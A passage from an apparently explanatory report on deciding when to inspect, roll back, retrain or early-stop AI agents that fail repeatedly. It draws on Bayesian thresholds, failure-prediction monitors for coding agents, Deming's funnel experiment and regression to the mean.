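The same rule triggers intervention after far fewer failures when each failure is more informative. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models trained on a puzzle game in which a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. With one move left, switching to the hammer gives up an 80% chance of winning if the lock is normal, while staying with the key gives up a certain win if the lock has changed.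 F is therefore 0.8 and M is 1, which puts the threshold at 44%. One failure of the key raises the probability of a changed lock from 5% to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%, so it is best to switch after two. Each failure of the key multiplies the odds by five, compared with 1.02 for each failure of the 2% agent.

Nobody knows the costs F and M exactly, but doubling or halving either one moves the threshold by only about 34 failures, because each failure multiplies the evidence of a broken policy. The rule also assumes that the next review will show whether the agent is broken, but a healthy agent has a 13% chance of failing all of the next 100 attempts too. Allowing for that lowers the retraining threshold slightly, from 201 failures to 194.

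The kind of defect matters more. If the suspected fault would lower the success rate to 0.5%, the agent would still achieve a quarter of its usual successes, so each failure is weaker evidence of the fault and waiting does less harm. The log check is then worth doing after 62 failures and the retraining after 286.

### From inspection to retraining

The rule puts several possible actions in sequence. The costs below are illustrative, with M fixed at 100. The last column is for a newly updated agent, where a defect is more plausible from the start.

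| Action | F | Probability of a defect needed | Failures needed, 5% prior | Failures needed, 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and test the grader | 10 | 9% | 32 | 0 |
| Rerun 20 tasks solved before | 20 | 17% | 67 | 0 |
| Restart the same version on fresh machines | 50 | 33% | 112 | 35 |
| Roll back to an earlier version | 100 | 50% | 146 | 69 |
| Retrain | 300 | 75% | 201 | 123 |

Of the options in the table, rerunning solved tasks gives the most evidence per attempt. Under the Beta distribution used earlier for differences between tasks, a healthy agent has an 18% chance of succeeding again on a task that it solved on its only attempt. A failure on the rerun therefore multiplies the odds of a total breakdown by 1.22, compared with 1.02 for a failure on a fresh task. If the agent fails when rerun once on each of 20 such tasks, the odds rise 57-fold, as much as they would after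 200 failures on fresh tasks.

A check that finds nothing should also lower the estimated odds of a defect. Suppose the logs and the grader test would together expose 70% of the defects that an agent like this could have. If neither reveals one, the odds of a defect fall to 30% of what they were, and the retraining threshold rises from 201 failures to 260. An operator who ignores clean results while working through the list will retrain too soon.

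It's worth saving a copy of the agent before a restart or a rollback, because either can destroy the evidence of what went wrong and, without a copy, makes it impossible to compare the old state with the new one later. A rollback also loses whatever the newer version did better, and a retrained agent needs a new base rate. F should include these drawbacks, which are easy to forget while a streak is growing.

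Restarting a training run throws away progress that the reward curve may not show. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave a fixed amount of training either to one run or to several fresh starts, and counted the seeds (out of ten) in which the model learned to switch tools. It learned in nine seeds with one undivided run, but in only seven, five and three when the training was split into two, four and eight starts. Further training of runs that had failed to learn worked in 21 of 30 cases, which is not clearly different from nine in ten for runs from scratch. The researchers advise continuing a stalled run instead of starting over. This advice applies to runs that have shown little improvement. If training has destroyed an ability, a saved earlier version is the better starting point.

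### What waiting costs

Waiting to intervene also has a downside, which is less visible because no one has to approve the wait. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents can no longer succeed. Their operators check after every attempt and retrain any agent that fails all of its first L attempts. Retraining a healthy agent loses 300 attempts.

| Retrain after | Healthy agents retrained | Cost of retraining them | Attempts wasted by broken agents | Total |
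|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 failures | 346 | 103,800 | 2,500 | 106,300 |
| 100 | 126 | 37,800 | 5,000 | 42,800 |
| 149 | 47 | 14,000 | 7,500 | 21,500 |
| 201 | 16 | 4,900 | 10,100 | 15,000 |
| 300 | 2 | 700 | 15,000 | 15,700 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 100 | 20,000 | 20,100 |

Retraining at 50 failures is a disaster, but waiting for 400 costs about as much as acting at 149. The total is lowest at about 235 failures and changes little between 200 and 300. (The minimum lies above 201 because these operators look after every attempt, so they can wait a little longer without committing to another 100.)

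The table counts only the cost of the attempts. If a success is worth much more than it costs to produce, or if other people are building on the agent's results, M is larger and the operator should act earlier. M also grows with the time between reviews. At 50 attempts a day, an operator who checks once a month leaves a broken agent running for 1,500 attempts. Setting M to 1,500 lowers the threshold for retraining from 75% to 17%, which is reached after only 67 failures. Checking more often is usually better than lowering the threshold. The faults in Claude Code that went unresolved for weeks in spring 2026 were easy to reverse once Anthropic had found them, and most of the damage came from the delay.

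### Stopping attempts and runs early

The same trade-off applies within a single attempt. Stopping one that looks likely to fail saves the resources it would still have used, but some of the stopped attempts would have succeeded.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models to do this for coding agents. The monitor reads the agent's last three steps at regular intervals and estimates the probability of failure. It stops the attempt if that probability crosses a threshold set on past successes. To decide whether this pays, they compare three shares: g is the share of the agent's running cost that stopping saves, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r is the share of successes lost. The cost per success changes by a factor of

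(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so stopping lowers it only if g > m + r.

This break-even point holds when a lost success is worth the average cost of producing one. If a success is worth V times that, the condition becomes g > m + r × V. The table applies both versions to recorded runs of two models, and its last column gives the V at which the savings disappear.

| Benchmark and agent | Failures stopped | Successes lost | Change in cost per success | Break-even V |
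|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 1% | −4.5% | 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% | none |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 28% | −24% | 1.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 8% | −31% | 4.3 |

The third row looks like a clear gain, but the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144. Anyone who values a solved task at more than 1.6 times its cost would have done better to let every attempt finish. The monitor had the same threshold on both benchmarks for that agent and lost 1% of successes on one and 28% on the other, although it ranked failures about equally well on both. Successful attempts were longer on SWE-Bench Pro, so they faced more checks, and a single bad score was enough to end them. (The Pro tasks came from only three software projects, so the exact figures could easily differ elsewhere.)

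An accurate monitor can still lose money. Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other monitor, and on SWE-bench Verified it would have saved 16% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's running cost. But its checks cost 45% as much as running Sonnet, so the cost per success rose by 35%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where Sonnet's attempts cost more, all three Claude models that Liang and colleagues tried as monitors saved more than they cost.

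The 2% agent has too few past successes to set the threshold, the same problem it has with E-valuator. Liang and colleagues used 90 past successes for the GPT agent. The 2% agent would otherwise seem an ideal candidate, since it spends 98% of its budget on failures.

Early stopping has also helped during training, where losing a success matters less because the next batch brings more. In *ESPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained math models and stopped an answer when the model had been choosing words it rated well below its first choice and a second network also predicted little reward. The larger of their two models averaged 73.2% on three sets of problems, against 71.2% with standard training, and used 22% fewer tokens. On the one set where they tried stopping answers at random, equally often, it did worse than not stopping at all. So the gain came from choosing the right answers to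 stop, not from the shorter training data.

Their method cut off 2.7% of the answers that would have been correct. They define the figure this way, though one sentence in the paper reads as 2.7% of all answers. If a model is right half the time, the second reading would double the share of correct answers lost. The difference is much larger for an agent with a 2% success rate, because 2.7% of all its attempts is more than all of its successes.

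Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, went further and used each stopped attempt's predicted result as its reward. They trained a model to do customer-service tasks, which it initially solved 20.8% of the time.

| Training compute saved | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| none | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.6% |
| 47% | 31.9% |
| 63% | 28.3% |

Each setting was run three times, with a spread of two to four points between runs, so the first three rows are hard to tell apart. The downward trend is still believable, and at 63% the model had lost nearly half of what it would have gained. The predictor also needs examples of both success and failure on each task, so it can't be used for a task the agent has never solved.

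Mistakes matter more when the decision is whether to stop a whole run. Claret, Gygax and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT*, studied a method that evolves small neural networks over 17 generations, which they used to recognize handwritten digits. With most settings, the networks never do better than guessing, which scores 10%. Their rule ends a run after three generations if its typical best score is still 14% or less. In a test on 180 runs, it cut the computing by 41.6% but stopped 8 of the 83 runs that would have succeeded. The saving depends on the share of runs that the rule stops, and about half of the 180 were runs it had stopped and the researchers then resumed.

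They consider the loss of eight runs acceptable, and for the average result it is. But a search like this is usually meant to find one very good network. When they replayed the rule on 824 runs from the late stage of an earlier search, it kept only 31% of the top fifth and would have stopped the best run of all, which started slowly. A rule that loses little when all successes count equally can lose most of the value when it comes from a few of them.

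Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image classifiers and tried to predict each one's result from the first third of its training. Given one run from the better half of a group and one from the worse half, their predictor ranked the two correctly at least 98% of the time. In one setting it still missed 19 of 289 later failures, mostly runs that began reasonably and then stalled or collapsed. Despite the predictor's accuracy, they advise against stopping runs automatically and want a person to review each case, because ending a good run can't be undone.

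Having an engineer spend ten minutes reviewing a run before stopping it adds little to the cost when the run costs thousands of dollars, but it is a poor use of the engineer's time for small runs. Review is also worthwhile for runs with long plateaus, like the Manufactoria model that improved suddenly after about 350,000 attempts. If a rule stops a run automatically, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded, so the rule's mistaken stops never appear in its record.

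### Options that nobody tries again

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this problem the *hot stove effect*. People and organizations avoid options that have gone badly, and if the cause was bad luck, avoiding the option prevents them from discovering the mistake. An option that did well through good luck gets more trials, which soon bring their estimate of its value back down.

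*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even if the learner only tries an option less often, without dropping it. Suppose an option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative.

- After an average of +1, the ten new trials dilute the lucky start, and the expected final average is 2/12, or 0.17.
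- After an average of −1, the one new trial barely changes anything, and the expected final average is −2/3, or −0.67.

Both starts are equally likely, but their errors don't cancel. The final average across all learners is −0.14 instead of zero, and 59% of learners end up below zero. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so it is worst for the most variable options. It shrinks with more samples, but learners may not take them. Careful reasoning only partly helps. Denrell proves that the beliefs of ideal Bayesian learners are right on average, but with bell-curve payoffs and a bell-curve prior, most of those learners still underestimate the option.

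Rare, large payoffs make the error from stopping early much worse. Policy B wins 100 on 2% of its attempts, while policy A always earns 1. Many operators each try B 30 times, drop it if it has won nothing, and otherwise continue to 1,000 attempts. About 55% of them drop it and continue to believe it is worth nothing. The rest estimate a value close to the true mean of 2. The average estimate across all the operators is 0.94, which would put B behind A. Every operator calculated correctly, but those who dropped B will never see a result that corrects their estimate.

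The remedy is to keep trying abandoned options occasionally. If an operator who has dropped B still gives it one attempt in 20, B gets 50 of the next 1,000 attempts, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of those 50 wins. These attempts are wasted when the option really is bad, so retrying makes sense mainly for options that the operator dropped after few attempts.

Training can narrow a model's choices in a related way. In the puzzle game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the models first learned from recorded games and then trained on their own results. When the recorded games often showed a player switching from the key to the hammer in time, further training usually taught the model to switch at the right moment. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training instead reduced the small probability that the model gave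 to switching by between a quarter and a half. The key usually worked, so the model kept earning rewards for using it. It hardly ever tried the hammer at the right time, so it hardly ever earned a reward for switching.

With four to eight times the training budget, the result reversed, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 level. The best predictor was the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, although that number is specific to this game and these very small models. Estimating the expected count in advance is still useful for a team deciding whether to stop a run, because a budget that will produce only two or three such groups may leave the model less flexible than it was before.

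### Correcting random variation

Many interventions are small corrections that don't abandon anything, such as rewording an instruction after a bad day or extending a time limit after a timeout. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called such changes "tampering" when they respond to chance, and illustrated the harm with a funnel. According to the Deming Institute, a person drops marbles through the funnel onto a target and moves the funnel to try to get them closer.

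Pyzdek, in *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, lists Deming's rules for moving the funnel. The best is to aim it at the target and leave it alone. The most tempting is to move it after every drop by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction, and this doubles the variance. To see why, let e₁ be the random scatter of the first marble. The funnel was aimed correctly, so the correction moves it off target by −e₁. The second marble lands at

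e₂ − e₁

The two scatters are independent, so their variances add, and the result has twice the variance of e₂ alone. Every later drop also has twice the variance, because each correction cancels the previous one and replaces it with an offset based on the latest random error. Another rule, placing the funnel over the spot where the last marble came to rest, makes the funnel wander away from the target without limit.

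*Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) describes a classroom test of this with a small catapult. When three students launched the ball without adjusting the catapult, the statistical limits on its distance were 11.1 inches apart. When they could adjust it to hit a target of 80 inches, the limits widened to 28.1 inches, while the average moved only from about two inches beyond the target to about one inch short of it. Then the students held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time, and the limits narrowed to 8.9 inches. The test involved only one team, and practice may explain part of the last improvement, but it can't explain why the limits widened when the students made adjustments.

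If a healthy agent succeeds on 2% of attempts, an engineer who changes something whenever it fails 50 times in a row is reacting to chance, like someone moving the funnel in Deming's experiment. The agent will produce such a streak about once every 87 attempts, if the count restarts each time. Over 1,000 attempts, the engineer will make 11 or 12 unnecessary changes on average. There will be fewer than two successes between changes on average, which is too few to tell which changes helped.

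The funnel experiment doesn't prove that people should leave processes alone. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that its conditions are uncommon in industries such as chemicals, where material flows continuously and active correction has worked very well for decades. The doubling depends on the aim staying fixed. If the funnel drifts at random by a tenth of the marbles' scatter with each drop, leaving it alone is better than correcting each miss in full for about the first 100 drops. After that, the accumulated drift outweighs the noise that full corrections add, and the results of never adjusting keep getting worse. Correcting by a small fraction of each miss works better than either approach.

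Agents drift as websites change and tasks wear out, so an operator can't always leave them alone. Shraim explains that Walter Shewhart, who founded statistical quality control at Bell Labs, designed the control chart to keep the losses from both false alarms and missed defects reasonably low. Operators can use CUSUM and the other monitors to limit both kinds of loss when successes are rare.

### Why fixes seem to work

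Suppose the operator restarts the server after 100 straight failures, and the agent succeeds 40 attempts later. The success is weak evidence that the restart helped, although it is natural to think so. A healthy agent with a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of at least one success in its next 100 attempts, with or without a restart. People usually intervene after an unusually bad stretch, and an ordinary stretch tends to follow, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*.

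Even a harmful change will often pass such a test. If the change halves the true success rate from 2% to 1%, there is still a 63% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts, and the observed rate will then have risen from 0%.

A success after the restart should make the operator less inclined to believe that the agent ever had a defect. After 100 failures, the probability of a defect was 28%. Suppose the restart would cure a defect half the time. A success can come from an agent that was always healthy or from one that the restart cured, but not from one that is still broken. Ruling out that last case lowers the probability that there was ever a defect to 17%. The success is good evidence that the agent works now, but the operator can't tell from it whether the restart cured anything, because cured agents and agents that never had a defect both succeed 2% of the time.

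To find out whether the fix had any effect, the operator also has to run the unmodified version on the same tasks, over the same period, with the same limits and grader. If both versions are healthy and each makes 100 attempts, there is only a 12% chance that the modified one succeeds at least once while the other never does. If the unmodified version can't succeed and the fix made it healthy, the chance is 87%. The operator should choose the number of attempts beforehand and run new attempts for both versions. The 100 failures that prompted the fix can't serve as the comparison, since the operator intervened because those results were so bad.

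A stricter standard, used earlier for paired comparisons, requires five disagreements that all favor the modified version. Meeting it at $300 per attempt would cost about $75,000 on fresh tasks, or roughly $8,000 on tasks the agent has solved before, just for runs of the version the operator believes is broken.

Sometimes the comparison isn't worth even $8,000. If the fix was a restart and leaving it in place costs nothing, the operator gains little from knowing whether it was necessary and can carry on. The comparison is worth paying for when the fix is expensive to keep or might have done harm, or when the team is about to apply it to every other agent.
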